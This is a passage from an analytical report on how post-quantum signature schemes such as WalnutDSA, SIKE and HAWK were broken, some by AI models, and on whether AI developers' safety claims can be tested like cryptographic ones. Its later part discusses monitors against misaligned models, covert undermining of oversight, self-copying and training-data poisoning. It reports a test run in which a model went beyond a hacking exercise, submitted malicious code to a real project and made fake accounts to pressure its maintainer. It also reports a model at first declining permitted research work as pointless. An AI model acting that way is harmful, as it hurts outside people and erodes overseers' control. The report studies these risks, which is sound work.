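Beullens and Blackburn's fastest attack was more damaging because it reversed E-multiplication itself. They could use the public key to compute a substitute private key, which let them sign any message. A forgery took less than a second at the 128-bit security level and 39 seconds at the 256-bit level.

These forgeries were about 4,500 crossings long. At the 256-bit level that was a normal length, since genuine signatures averaged between about 2,700 and 5,300 crossings depending on how the signer rewrote them. At the 128-bit level the forgeries were longer than genuine signatures, but the NIST software accepted them. A slower version of the attack took four seconds at that level and produced signatures of about 900 crossings, shorter than genuine ones. A limit on length, the designers' answer to Hart's team, therefore did not prevent forgery. Beullens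 and Blackburn concluded that nobody could credibly base cryptography on E-multiplication until researchers understood its structure better.

In its replies to the published analyses, SecureRF (2019) accepted that the attack ran as described and proposed larger parameters. At the 128-bit level, the numbers in the tables would come from a set of about 2 billion instead of 32. The company also changed the cloaking elements to remove a feature that had made the attack faster. It calculated that the attack would then take 2^142 operations at the lower security level and 2^277 at the higher one, and said the researchers had confirmed the formula behind these figures.

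The larger parameters came at a price, which Beullens and Blackburn measured on a desktop computer using the software submitted to NIST.

| | 128-bit, original | 128-bit, revised | 256-bit, original | 256-bit, revised |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Public key | 83 bytes | 780 bytes | 128 bytes | 1,552 bytes |
| Average signature | 713 bytes | 1,308 bytes | 1,296 bytes | 2,409 bytes |
| Signing time | 39.5 ms | 59.2 ms | 155.2 ms | 223.1 ms |
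| Verification time | 0.05 ms | 0.09 ms | 0.07 ms | 0.20 ms |

WalnutDSA had previously had the smallest combined public key and signature size of all the signature schemes in the process. It lost that position with the new parameters, and Beullens and Blackburn wrote that it also seemed to lose its performance advantage over other post-quantum signatures generally. They added that arithmetic on much larger numbers would be harder to implement on the small processors that SecureRF had designed the scheme for.

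The designers disputed the point about speed. In their 2020 paper, Anshel and colleagues reported that WalnutDSA was 12 to 25 times faster on most platforms than ECDSA, a widely used signature standard, and 31 times faster on one small microcontroller. But a quantum computer would break ECDSA, so these figures don't show how WalnutDSA compares with other post-quantum candidates. The designers also ranked it among the fastest quantum-resistant schemes for verification, though verification on the desktop had become 1.8 to 2.7 times slower than in the original submission.

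### Attacks that larger numbers did not stop

In May 2018, Kotov, Menshov and Ushakov published *An Attack on the Walnut Digital Signature Algorithm*, which describes an attack that worked on the braids alone. It did not involve E-multiplication, so the size of the numbers in the tables made no difference. An eavesdropper who only collected signatures could strip out the cloaking elements and recover a substitute for the private key. They reported success on every randomly generated instance they tried, including instances with the parameters that the designers had just suggested.

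*The Cracking of WalnutDSA* (Escribano Pablos, González Vasco and colleagues, 2019), a survey of the attacks, explained that a limit on length could not stop this one either, because the substitute key produces the same signatures as the real key. The survey gave a lower success rate for the step that removes the cloaking elements, close to 80% or 100% depending on the type used.

SecureRF objected that Kotov's team had not estimated the work their attack required, and that their program ran orders of magnitude slower than the earlier attacks. The company still changed the scheme so that the signer would hide additional cloaking elements at random positions. It calculated that six of them would be enough for 128-bit security and twelve for 256-bit security, assuming that an attacker had to search through all the possible orderings of the strings to remove each element.

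Merz and Petit (2019), in *Factoring Products of Braids via Garside Normal Form*, disputed that assumption and broke the repaired scheme with a different attack. They showed that rewriting a signature did not hide its parts well enough. Since anyone can compute the encoded message, an attacker could find it inside the signature and replace it with the encoding of another message. The attack needed only one valid signature. At the 128-bit level, the computation took less than a second and worked on 99.8% of signatures. At the 256-bit level, it took a few seconds and worked on 100%. The forgeries were as long as genuine signatures.

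None of the earlier repairs helped against this attack. The designers had increased the size of the numbers to stop Beullens and Blackburn, and had the signer place hidden cloaking elements around the message to answer Kotov's team, but the attack did not depend on the size of the numbers or on how many cloaking elements there were. Making the private braids more than 50 times longer only slowed the attack to a few minutes. Adding strings lowered the success rate, but it also made keys larger and verification slower.

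Merz and Petit told the designers about their attack on August 20, 2018, and published it on November 21. They and the designers independently came up with the same countermeasure of putting hidden cloaking elements inside the encoded message as well. Merz and Petit expected this to take at least 30 extra elements at the lower security level and 60 at the higher one, which would make signatures longer and slower to produce.

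WalnutDSA was not among the second-round candidates NIST announced in January 2019. Forging a signature in under a second against a 128-bit security target is a break by any definition in use, including the cautious one in Bernstein's survey.

### Did the repairs make the scheme secure?

The designers continued to defend WalnutDSA. In March 2019, *Defeating the Hart, Kim, Micheli, Pascuel-Perez, Petit, Quek Attack on WalnutDSA* (Anshel, Atkins and colleagues, 2019) argued that the first forgeries were invalid because of their length and that a "modest" increase in parameters would block them anyway. Two months later, in a paper answering all four teams, Anshel and colleagues set out parameters that they said defeated each attack. In 2020 they again concluded that their current choices defeated all known attacks. The revised scheme combined a limit of about 16,000 crossings with larger parameters,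 a new way of encoding messages, and cloaking elements throughout the signature.

That conclusion may well be correct. Beullens and Blackburn accepted that the new parameters countered their attacks, and Merz and Petit said the best defence they had found was extra cloaking inside the message. The only open dispute was over how many hidden elements were needed to resist Kotov's attack. But the designers could say something similar at each earlier stage, and a different attack followed each time.

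SecureRF chose the larger parameters to make Beullens and Blackburn's attack impractical, and against them that attack would take 2^142 operations. But the running time of Merz and Petit's attack does not depend on the size of the numbers, and it took under a second against a version with the same enlarged set of numbers. A repair designed to block one attack gives no assurance about attacks that exploit something else.

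The repairs could not provide evidence that the underlying problem is hard. In 2020 Anshel and colleagues wrote that they "believe" reversing E-multiplication to be infeasible for sufficiently large parameters. Beullens and Blackburn had already reversed it at the sizes submitted to NIST, so the belief now applied only to larger ones. The designers also cited E-multiplication's resemblance to a hash function that Gilles Zémor proposed in 1991, which they said nobody had broken. But Hart and colleagues had listed Zémor's function among the cases in which researchers had already solved the underlying problem.

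Weaknesses kept appearing after NIST dropped the scheme. A referee of the designers' 2020 paper noticed that an attacker might be able to remove the encoded message from a signature by deleting a single string, and the designers changed the encoding again. In their own tests, a simple search removed one earlier kind of cloaking element 25% of the time.

It would be unfair to fault WalnutDSA alone for lacking a proof of security, since nobody has proved that lattice problems are hard either, and designers of lattice schemes also choose parameters according to the best known attack. But for WalnutDSA, the best known attack was a much less reliable guide. SDitH lost only a few bits of security, which a repair restored, whereas WalnutDSA's 128-bit parameters could be broken in about a second, and so could the larger parameters its designers then chose. By 2020, so many parts of WalnutDSA were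 new that outsiders had had little time to study that version.

NIST's method worked well on each version it tested. Because the security definition was precise and anyone could check a forgery, the designers conceded within days that Hart's attack worked, and they acknowledged Merz and Petit's as well. The remaining dispute was always about the next version, and a successful attack on the previous one could show very little about whether the new one was secure.

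The designers later sought to publish a specification for using WalnutDSA on the internet. The IETF, which develops technical standards for the internet, did not object to publication but asked for a note saying that it "takes no position" on the claim that the scheme is secure against quantum computers.

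## Why did some candidates fall only after years of review?

Rainbow, SIKE and HAWK each got through at least two rounds of NIST's review before someone published the attack that ended its chances. Rainbow and SIKE fell in the main competition in 2022. HAWK fell in the signature competition in July 2026, to an attack that an AI system found. Each attack exploited a feature that the designers had added to an underlying hard problem, and the underlying problem is still unsolved.

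### Rainbow

Jintai Ding and Dieter Schmidt proposed Rainbow in 2005 as a more efficient form of UOV. A UOV public key is a list of quadratic equations. The private key is a secret set of inputs for which every equation gives zero, and anyone who finds that set can sign. Rainbow hides a second secret set inside the first, which allows shorter keys and signatures. In July 2020 NIST named it one of three signature finalists, along with Dilithium and Falcon.

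By then, Rainbow had been public for 15 years, and its designers had chosen its parameters based on how much computation several well-known families of attack required. Later in 2020, Ward Beullens described UOV and Rainbow in simpler terms, hoping that more cryptanalysts would study them. He also found two new attacks, which he estimated reduced the computation needed to recover a Rainbow key by a factor of between 2^20 and 2^55, depending on the parameter set.

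In February 2022 Beullens published a much better attack. The attacker picks a random input and derives 64 linear equations from it. For about one input in 16, some member of the inner secret set satisfies them all. The linear equations cut the unknowns from 96 to 32, and the attacker solves the public key's 64 quadratic equations for those 32. If there is no solution, the attacker picks another input. On the smallest second-round parameter set, Beullens recovered a private key in 53 hours on average on an ordinary laptop.

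The attack needed only linear algebra and a standard method for solving quadratic equations. It exploits restrictions that the inner set places on the equations, so it does not apply to plain UOV. Rainbow's designers could have chosen larger parameters, but the scheme would then have lost much of its advantage over UOV. NIST did not select Rainbow in July 2022, and UOV is now a candidate in the signature competition.

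### SIKE

SIKE is a key encapsulation mechanism that uses elliptic curves, which have a rule for adding two points to get a third. An isogeny is a map from one such curve to another that preserves this addition. Each user picks a secret isogeny from a fixed starting curve and publishes the curve where it ends. Finding an isogeny between two given curves seems to be hard even for a quantum computer. But two users need extra information to arrive at the same secret, so each also publishes where their secret isogeny sends certain fixed points.

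David Jao and Luca De Feo proposed the method in 2011. Christophe Petit showed in 2017 that the extra points could help an attacker, but only in variants with lopsided parameters that SIKE did not use. If anything, confidence in SIKE grew during the review. Other researchers calculated that the best known attack would take more computing resources than the designers had assumed, so the designers offered smaller keys in the second round. In early July 2022, NIST kept SIKE for a fourth round.

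Wouter Castryck and Thomas Decru broke it before the month was over. They used a 1997 theorem by the number theorist Ernst Kani about gluing two elliptic curves together into a two-dimensional object. The attacker guesses a small part of the secret isogeny and uses the published points to build a map between such objects. If the guess is right, the map leads to an object that splits into two curves, which almost never happens after a wrong guess. The attacker can therefore confirm the secret one small part at a time.

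The first version of their paper reported that breaking the smallest parameter set took about an hour on a single processor core. The Ars Technica report *Post-quantum encryption contender is taken out by single-core PC and 1 hour* gives the same figure. The later, published version of the paper gives about ten minutes.

Larger parameters could not make SIKE secure, because the attack's running time grows only slowly with key size. SIKE's designers conceded that it was insecure. SQIsign, which also relies on isogenies but does not publish the kind of points the attack exploited, is still in the signature competition. Its current version uses Kani's theorem to run faster.

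### HAWK

HAWK appealed to NIST because it was fast, needed only whole-number arithmetic and had signatures of 555 bytes. Its private key describes a very regular lattice, and its public key describes the same lattice in a disguise that an attacker has to undo. The best published method was to search the lattice for unusually short vectors, which takes exponentially more work as the number of dimensions grows.

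Several attacks on related problems had come close to working on HAWK. In slides for a talk, Ludo Pulles, one of HAWK's designers, listed two and wrote that HAWK had "dodged two bullets". One attack worked only on lattices with a simpler structure than HAWK's, and the other needed a number system with a property that HAWK's lacks. When NIST advanced HAWK in May 2026, it said the earlier techniques did not seem to apply. It also described HAWK's security assumptions as "relatively novel" and asked for more analysis of this problem.

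A year earlier, van Gent and Pulles (2025) had worked out most of an attack in their paper *HAWK*. Any lattice of HAWK's kind has a few obvious symmetries, which are ways of rearranging its points that leave the lattice as a whole unchanged. They showed that if an attacker knew just one more symmetry, recovering the key would become a problem in half as many dimensions, and HAWK would lose half its bits of security. They did not know how to find such a symmetry, and wrote that HAWK's security was unaffected.

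Claude Mythos Preview, an AI model from Anthropic, found the missing symmetry. *HAWK-n Key Recovery Reduces to SVP in Dimension n/2 + 1* (Straznickas and Weis, 2026) gives the full attack. HAWK builds its numbers from ζ, a complex number that equals 1 when raised to a certain power. The arithmetic still works if one swaps ζ for its inverse or for −ζ. The new attack uses the swap for −ζ in three steps, whereas every earlier attack of this type that Straznickas and Weis knew of had used only the inverse.

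1. Applying the swap to the private key B gives a different matrix, τ(B). The attacker knows neither, but the matrix B⁻¹τ(B), which measures how they differ, is one of the shortest vectors in a lattice that anyone can compute from the public key. This lattice has n dimensions, where the original has 2n.
2. The new lattice is almost a plain cubic grid. An algorithm that Léo Ducas, another of HAWK's designers, had published for cubic grids can be adapted to find its shortest vectors by solving problems in only n/2 + 1 dimensions.
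3. The right short vector supplies the symmetry that van Gent and Pulles needed, and their method turns it into a key that signs as well as the original.

An attacker on HAWK-512, the smaller of the two parameter sets meant for use, now has to solve problems in 257 dimensions rather than the 452 that HAWK's designers had expected.

| | HAWK-512 | HAWK-1024 |
|---|---|---|
| NIST's threshold for its category | 2^143 | 2^272 |
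| Designers' estimate of the best attack | 2^150 | 2^288 |
| New attack, upper bound | 2^108 | 2^182 |
| New attack, heuristic estimate | 2^80.8 | 2^146.5 |

All of these figures count gates. The upper bound uses the number of steps that Straznickas and Weis could prove sufficient, and the heuristic estimate uses the designers' own method for predicting how the search would behave in practice. Only the heuristic estimate comes close to halving the bits of security. Even on the upper bound, HAWK-512 misses its target by a factor of 2^35, or about 34 billion, so it counts as broken under the definition in Bernstein's survey.

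Unlike the attack that broke SIKE, the attack on HAWK still takes exponential time, and nobody has run it on HAWK-512. At the prices in NIST's bitcoin-mining estimate, 2^108 operations would cost about 540 million dollars, before counting memory. The researchers demonstrated the attack on HAWK-256, a deliberately small parameter set that the designers had published as a challenge, and recovered a key within a few hours on a 96-core server.

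Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) reports that finding, developing and checking the attack took about 60 hours and cost roughly $100,000 at the company's prices for using the model. Several copies of the model worked in parallel, reading the literature and running experiments. One copy rejected the key idea as infeasible, but reversed that assessment after a second copy made it work. The person supervising them knew theoretical computer science but was not an expert in lattices, and mostly gave advice on project management.

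Anthropic announced the attack on July 28, 2026, and HAWK's designers withdrew the scheme the next day. Doubling the key size would restore the lost security, but HAWK's whole purpose was to be more efficient than its rivals. Leiden University's *AI helps uncover weakness in cryptographic method of Leiden researchers* (2026) quotes Ducas as saying that the team had knowingly taken a risk for efficiency and had gone "one step too far".

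### Why nobody found the attacks sooner

One explanation is that there are too few cryptanalysts for so many schemes. Fourteen candidates were under review when Liu appealed for more attacks in December 2025, 14 months into the round. NIST evidently wanted more attacks than it was getting, though Liu did not say that analysts were scarce. The cryptographer Matthew Green wrote on his blog, Cryptography Engineering, that too few people had ever worked on the hard problems behind public-key cryptography, even the old ones like RSA, for anyone to be certain that no good attacks remained.

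HAWK, however, fell despite attention from researchers. Straznickas and Weis cite six papers from 2024 and 2025 alone that attack HAWK's problem or close relatives of it. Few people knew all the relevant tools and had time to try combinations of them, most of which would fail. Two of the tools in the final attack came from HAWK's own designers, and Saarinen (2026), in *On AI & Cryptanalysis*, observed that the team knew most of the ingredients well. Van Gent thought afterwards that only one modest step had been missing.

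The better explanation for HAWK is that nobody had applied the known tools thoroughly enough. Green reached the same conclusion. This explanation also fits Rainbow, since Beullens needed only existing mathematics, a clearer description of the scheme, and the patience to keep looking after his first attacks fell short. He found all of those attacks himself. With so few people searching, a scheme could stay in the competition for years because the right person was busy with something else.

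SIKE fell late for a different reason. The attack used Kani's theorem, which had been in print for 25 years, but in a branch of geometry that few cryptographers read. Jao told Ars Technica that the mathematical literature held a good deal of deep work that cryptographers, including him, did not understand well. Ten more experts in the usual attacks on isogenies might have spent the fourth round refining those attacks. The review needed someone from outside the field, and NIST's only way to recruit such a person is to publish the scheme and wait.

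### What AI attackers change

An AI model trained on most of the published literature can try many combinations of known tools without getting bored or needing a career reason to do it. That makes it well suited to attacks like the ones on Rainbow and HAWK, and makes those attacks cheap by the standards of research. For comparison, $100,000 would pay for perhaps a year of a cryptographer's time, which is roughly how long the line of research that van Gent and Pulles opened had gone unused.

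Ducas said that the last step is often easier because one knows where one wants to go, and that people had already done the harder part, which is finding the right direction. Leiden University adds that a human reached similar results later the same week. If that person already knew that an attack existed, the search would have been easier, but a human was clearly capable of the last step.

Anthropic's second result was against AES-128, which scrambles its input in ten rounds. Cryptanalysts often study versions with fewer rounds to see how much security margin the full cipher has. Mythos Preview made the best attack on a seven-round version 200 to 800 times faster. The attack still needs 2^105 messages chosen by the attacker, so it is far from practical even against the weakened cipher. The model at first declined to look for an attack, on the grounds that there was nothing left to find in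 such a well-studied cipher. The researcher had to keep telling it to aim higher.

The model took about a week to find that attack, and two researchers then needed nearly a month to become confident it was correct. Green thinks checking is now the bottleneck, because models are even better at producing results that look right than results that are right. But anyone can check an attack that recovers a real key, like the one on HAWK-256, by running the program.

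AI can also help with the checking. In June 2026, *Cryptanalysis of HAWK* (Nelson, Limbrey et al., 2026) described an attack far worse for HAWK than Anthropic's, one that would have recovered keys in polynomial time if four unproven assumptions held. Saarinen spent two days implementing it with the help of two AI models, using perhaps a few hundred prompts. The crucial step succeeded in 17 of 2,467 trials in dimension 8 and failed in all 51 trials in dimension 16. A related quantity that should have grown slowly jumped from 242 to 87,330. Saarinen traced the fault to the fourth assumption and published the refutation ten days after the paper appeared.

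Cong Ling, who had worked on the failed attack, responded to that July's events by writing to NIST's mailing list that "AI has beaten humans at cryptanalysis," adding that humans make mistakes and are slower. Saarinen's results suggest that people outside AI companies have this advantage too. In 2023 and 2024, an institute in the United Arab Emirates offered prizes for recovering keys from versions of the McEliece scheme, each with a difficulty rating. The hardest one solved by the deadline was rated 83. In 2026, Saarinen used an attack that came out of AI experiments to solve one rated 252 in about six minutes on a laptop. However, the ratings measure only how hard a brute-force attack would be, and the attack depends on unusual parameters, so it doesn't threaten Classic McEliece.

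A model's failure to break a scheme is better evidence that the scheme is secure if the model is good at breaking schemes. Anthropic and academics at ETH Zurich, Tel Aviv University and TU Berlin built CryptanalysisBench to measure that skill. It is a collection of ciphers that outsiders can use to test language models. By Anthropic's own account, within a year models went from failing against the most basic ciphers to finding flaws that experts had missed.

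### The lattice results of November 2026

In July Green wrote that AI models had not shown the groundbreaking intuition that a wholly new attack would need. But an internal research version of Claude has since produced a result that is harder to describe as a thorough use of known techniques. The result, a new quantum algorithm for problems on module lattices, appears in one of four papers on lattices that Anthropic released on November 30. Module lattices are the structured kind behind ML-KEM and ML-DSA, the standards NIST based on Kyber and Dilithium.

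Until then, the most practical attacks had ignored the extra structure of these lattices and treated them like any others, as *Answering your questions about Anthropic's lattice cryptography results* (Ryan, 2026) explains. The new algorithm uses that structure. The degree n (the size of each structured block) and the rank k (the number of blocks) determine the size of a module lattice. If k stays fixed, the algorithm's running time grows roughly as n^(log n). Leaving out constants, doubling n from 256 to 512 raises such a running time from 2^64 to 2^81, whereas a running time of 2^n would go from 2^256 to 2^512.

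However, the constants are enormous, and the number of operations also rises steeply with k. CIRG, the group of outside cryptographers who assessed the work, pointed out that ML-KEM and ML-DSA keep n at 256 and reach higher security levels by raising k, which makes the attack much harder. The group wrote that the attack would need far more than 2^1000 quantum operations even against the smallest parameter sets. Falcon reaches its higher level by doubling n, and Ryan includes it among the schemes whose strength cryptographers should reassess, although the attack does not break it either.

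Scott Aaronson, a quantum computing theorist, was more pessimistic. A few hours before the papers came out, Aaronson (2026), in *Now It Can Be Told*, wrote that nobody could any longer consider these structured problems hard for quantum computers, and that constants often improve. After the release, he added that much would depend on whether anyone could reduce the effect of the rank, according to excerpts in Tsai (2026), *Quasi-Polynomial Quantum Algorithms*. The standards remain unbroken in practice, but there is now less reason to trust them. This matters because ML-KEM now protects about 70% of the browser traffic that reaches the network company Cloudflare, as Martin (2026) reported in *AI ‘encryption-breaking’ discovery is not a threat, cryptographers say*. It usually works alongside an older scheme that still resists ordinary computers.

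Attacks with ordinary computers also improved slightly that month. OpenAI had refuted the Exponential Time Hypothesis, a conjecture about how hard certain logic problems are, and researchers used the refutation to derive attacks on structured lattices that are slightly faster than exponential. *Conditional Subexponential Attacks on Structured Learning with Errors* (2026), a note that ChatGPT wrote under the direction of the cryptographer Smart, works through one case and finds that such an attack would be faster than existing ones only for astronomically large problems.

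### What years of review are worth now

In Bernstein's survey, cryptanalysts broke about 6% of the surviving candidates each year after the first round. That rate depends as much on the attackers of 2019 to 2023 as on the schemes. If attackers suddenly get better, a scheme's past survival is weaker evidence that it will stay secure. The evidence is weakest for attacks that combine known tools, because AI models can now search for those with little effort. HAWK survived three years of public review, then fell after 60 hours of a model's work. A candidate that has survived three years of review today deserves less trust than it would have in 2025, unless someone has also tried to break it with a strong model.

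The earlier review was still useful, because human researchers had found HAWK's weak point and built most of the attack, and NIST had named the assumption that failed. Publishing the three schemes early also worked as intended, since they fell before NIST had standardised any of them. Green thinks AI cryptanalysis could hardly have come at a better time, because much of the world is still moving to the new schemes and can change its plans.

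Rainbow's inner set, SIKE's extra points and HAWK's number system all gave attackers something that the underlying problem would not have. Aaronson recalls asking, when NIST chose structured lattices in 2022, why people would not simply accept larger keys, and never getting an answer that fully made sense to him. The reason is presumably that nearly every scheme small and fast enough for wide use has some extra structure of this kind. But that structure is a warning that a reader can see on the first day of review, without waiting years for a break.

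An AI model's failure to break a scheme can also add to confidence in it. Anthropic reported that it had found no better attack with ordinary computers on any mainstream lattice scheme, and no better quantum attack on unstructured lattices. Other results in the same papers strengthened the theory behind unstructured lattices. CIRG counted all this as meaningful evidence in their favor. A failed attack is stronger evidence if the attacker tried hard, but human reviewers have rarely recorded how hard they tried. If nobody reports an attack on NIST's mailing list for a year, twenty people may have tried to break the scheme, or nobody may have.

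Hours of computation are easier to record. CIRG urged AI companies to publish what they tried, which systems resisted and how much effort they spent on each. Unless the companies publish such records, outsiders can't tell whether a candidate that survives the third signature round withstood attacks by the best available models or was never tested with them.

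## Can a claim about an AI system be stated precisely enough to be broken?

A signature scheme can fail in public because everyone agrees beforehand what counts as a failure. Some claims about AI systems could also define failure in advance. But the broadest claim developers now make, that a model's own behavior poses little risk, doesn't specify any event that would prove it false. Outside reviewers who examined such a claim in October 2026 agreed with it but found the evidence for it inadequate.

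### Claims about safeguards, abilities and conduct

Anthropic's 186-page *Risk Report*, published in August 2026, assesses whether the company's models could cause a catastrophe. It covers the most capable models Anthropic had as of July 15, chiefly Mythos 5 and an unreleased model called Model 2. Its claims fall into three groups.

Some claims about AI systems are about safeguards, the measures meant to stop people from misusing a model or to stop the model itself from doing harm. To prevent misuse, Anthropic screens conversations with classifiers designed to keep its models from helping anyone build a biological weapon, as The Next Web reported in *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*. Anthropic also has defenses against misaligned models, which don't reliably act as people intend, and claims that catastrophic harm from several kinds of misalignment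 is "likely to be mitigated".

A developer may also claim that a model lacks a dangerous ability. Anthropic, for example, wrote that its models "are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities", meaning the ability to deliberately undermine the company's oversight of them. A flat claim that a model can't do something is breakable in principle, because testers could refute it by getting the model to do it once. If they fail, it is harder to learn anything, because they may have used poor prompts or tasks that were too easy.

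METR (2026), an independent organisation that evaluates AI models, ran into this problem in June. It tried Mythos 5 on 38 of its hardest software tasks, and the model solved some that no public model had solved in METR's earlier tests. METR could not put an upper limit on the model's abilities because it did not have enough hard tasks ready. It still judged that Mythos 5 was probably unable to fully automate research projects lasting several weeks, but it had not measured this.

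Claims about a model's own conduct are the broadest. Anthropic wrote that unknown "severe pervasive misalignment is very unlikely", where "pervasive" means that it would appear across a wide range of situations. Anthropic concluded overall that the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment was low, whereas in February it had called the same risk very low.

### Safety cases

Developers have begun to support such claims with something close to a safety case, a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use and setting. Engineers write safety cases for nuclear plants and railways. Britain has required them from offshore oil operators since 1992, after a fire on the Piper Alpha platform killed 167 people. The main claim in a safety case rests on narrower claims, which are supported by evidence or by still narrower claims, so a critic can see which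 part to attack.

Anthropic tried this approach in October 2025. *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (Bowman, Wagner and colleagues, 2025) concluded that the company's models posed a very low but not fully negligible risk. The August 2026 report is more formal. It makes eight main claims about misalignment and treats expected harm as roughly the product of the likelihood of each kind of misalignment, the harm it would do, and the chance that countermeasures fail.

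Several of the other claims depend on the one about covert capabilities. For example, Anthropic argues that severe misalignment is unlikely partly because nobody has seen any, but this is good evidence only if the models could not have hidden it.

Another part of the argument depends on four steps. A model trying to do harm inside Anthropic would probably try many times. Many of those attempts would happen where the company monitors its models, the monitoring would catch at least one, and the staff could then limit the damage. If each step had a 90% chance of holding once the earlier ones held, there would be about a 66% chance that all four held.

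The step about catching at least one attempt also depends on why the monitor misses attempts. If each attempt has an independent one-in-ten chance of being caught, the monitor has a 96% chance of catching at least one in 30. But a model that has found a kind of attempt the monitor always misses could repeat it 30 times without being caught.

Anthropic considers eight pathways to catastrophe, such as a model copying itself to outside computers or poisoning the training data of its successors. One of its main claims is that "threat modeling is sufficient", meaning that the eight pathways cover enough of the danger. Like a known-attack statement, the list may be accurate and still omit a pathway nobody has thought of.

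### What METR made of the low-risk claim

METR reviewed the misalignment part of the report that October. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report and called their review "relatively lightweight". Anthropic could veto publication or redact any passage, but it redacted nothing, and METR did not change its conclusions during Anthropic's review. In March METR (2026) had fuller access for a review of the model Opus 4.6, including answers to more than two dozen questions.

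METR's best guess was that Anthropic was right and the risk was low, mainly because it judged that the models were not capable enough to cause a catastrophe. It gave much less weight to Anthropic's safeguards and alignment training. Some examples that Anthropic had left out of the public version made the reviewers think Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

Jurkovic and colleagues also called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment", and they were not confident that its methods would have revealed a higher risk if there had been one. These criticisms are consistent with judging the risk to be low, since a model that is too weak to cause a catastrophe is safe in that respect whatever its aims are. But developers are working to make their models more capable, so this reason for confidence gets weaker with each release.

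In its *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025), METR agreed that the risk was low partly because of the limits of the model, Opus 4. In May 2026, METR (2026) also accepted Anthropic's conclusion that there was very little risk of catastrophe from models automating research and development, but found that the evidence in the company's February report did not establish it. In both cases, METR agreed with Anthropic's conclusion without accepting that Anthropic had demonstrated it. The equivalent in NIST's process would be a candidate algorithm that no one had broken but that had not been studied enough.

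A further disagreement shows how much room the wording leaves for interpretation. Anthropic has an early warning threshold for when AI speeds up AI research dangerously, and its August report revised its threshold for automated AI research. In November, METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) again agreed that catastrophic risk was low, but found it plausible that the July models had already crossed the early warning threshold. This time METR had extensive non-public data, but its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) noted that much of the evidence had several plausible interpretations, and that both METR's and Anthropic's researchers were very unsure how to combine it.

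Ajeya Cotra, a METR researcher writing in a personal capacity, thinks it is too early to talk of verifying such claims. In *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (2026), she wrote that what companies say about losing control of AI is "far too high-level and imprecise" to confirm or disprove. She would rather have outside investigators produce concrete evidence and publish as much of it as they can. That may be the better use of their time for now, but it also means accepting that companies' claims are not yet precise enough for an attacker to break.

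### The forgery game and the low-risk claim, item by item

The signature-forgery game that NIST adopted has four ingredients. The table sets them beside Anthropic's claim that the catastrophic risk from misalignment is low.

| | Forging a signature | "Risk from misalignment is low" |
|---|---|---|
| Permitted actions | Read the full specification and the public key, and obtain signatures on up to 2^64 chosen messages | Blank |
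| Winning condition | A valid signature on a message that the user never signed | Blank, short of an actual catastrophe |
| Attacker's budget | For category 1, less computation than an AES-128 key search (about 2^143 gates) | Blank |
| Failure probability | Negligible within that budget | "Low", without a number |

The first entry is blank because the claim doesn't specify what a tester may do to the model. A tester might only send it messages, or might also give it tools, switch off its safeguards or retrain it. Without an agreed list of permitted actions, people can argue afterwards about whether a bad result counts.

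An incident that summer raised this question. The British government's AI Security Institute (AISI) gave Mythos 5 a hacking exercise in a simulated network, with a real internet connection and without the safeguards against hacking that Anthropic puts on its generally available models. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), the model went beyond the exercise and affected real people or organisations in nine of 43 runs. AISI (2026) found that, in the worst case, the model submitted malicious code to a real software project and created fake accounts to pressure the maintainer into accepting it. It reported that no real-world harm resulted.

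If Anthropic had claimed that Mythos 5 would never attack people outside an exercise, any one of the nine runs would have broken the claim. The claim that catastrophic risk is low survived all nine, and METR still agreed with it in October, more than two months after AISI made the incident public. That is not unreasonable, since a clumsy attack on one software project is far from a catastrophe. But it means that a tester could break the claim only by causing a catastrophe, which nobody could allow. Lesser evidence can only make the claim look better or worse.

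The attacker also differs. In the forgery game, the attacker is an outsider, and any expert with a laptop can take that role. When the claim is about a model's conduct, the possible attacker is the model, and outsiders can only create situations and watch what it does. Claims that a safeguard withstands misuse are closer to the cryptographic case because they have outside attackers.

Papernot (2018) had already raised the problem of missing budgets in *A Marauder's Map of Security and Privacy in Machine Learning*, which compares machine learning with the classic principles of computer security. One of those principles is to weigh the effort an attack takes against the attacker's resources. Papernot observed that early work on fooling models had accounted for the attacker's effort but most recent work had not. He attributed this to a surge of interest in image classifiers, whose inputs an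 attacker can alter almost instantly and however they like. For a misaligned model, a budget might specify the number of attempts, the tools available and the hours without supervision, none of which Anthropic's low-risk claim specifies.

Failure probability is the only entry filled in, but "low" could mean one in a hundred or one in a million, and the difference determines how much testing the claim needs. If each run has an independent chance p of failure, the probability that n runs all succeed is (1 − p)^n. For small p, this falls to 5% when n is about 3/p. To rule out a failure rate of one in a million with 95% confidence, a tester would need about three million runs without a failure. AISI's 43 runs were plenty to reveal behavior that occurs a fifth of the time, but they would almost certainly not have revealed something that occurs once in 10,000.

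AI companies do have data on that scale. After models broke into outside systems in several hacking exercises, Anthropic searched about 481 million transcripts for similar cases (*An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents*, 2026). An automated scan picked out 9.2 million with possible signs of internet access, and Claude reviewed those. The search found the four incidents Anthropic already knew about and no others as serious.

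That is useful evidence, though it depends on the scan detecting what it was meant to find, and an earlier search of 141,000 transcripts missed a whole set that turned out to have internet access. However many transcripts are sampled, they show only how often things go wrong in ordinary use, whereas an attacker looks for the one input in a trillion that works. The forgery game accounts for such an attacker by letting them choose every message.

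### Who decides that an attack succeeded

A cryptanalyst who recovers a private key can prove it by signing a message that someone else chooses, and anyone can check that signature in a fraction of a second.

To tell whether an AI model's output is harmful, someone has to judge it. They might have to decide whether a set of laboratory instructions would help to make a weapon, which nobody can responsibly test by following them. Judges may also disagree about how much the instructions add to what is in a textbook.

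An AI agent's conduct is no easier to judge. In a June progress report, METR (2026) plotted incidents involving agents on two scales, one for deceptiveness and one for how far the agent had knowingly exceeded what the user intended. Both are worth measuring, but they are matters of degree, and the second requires an opinion about what the user intended and what the agent "knew". Neither scale gives the pass-or-fail result that checking a digital signature does.

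Claims about language models are also harder to test because the models usually pick their words partly at random. The same instructions may lead to an attack in one run and an ordinary answer in the next, so a critic who reports a single bad run may not be able to reproduce it. A developer's failure to reproduce it doesn't prove that it was a fluke.

### Revised models and recognised tests

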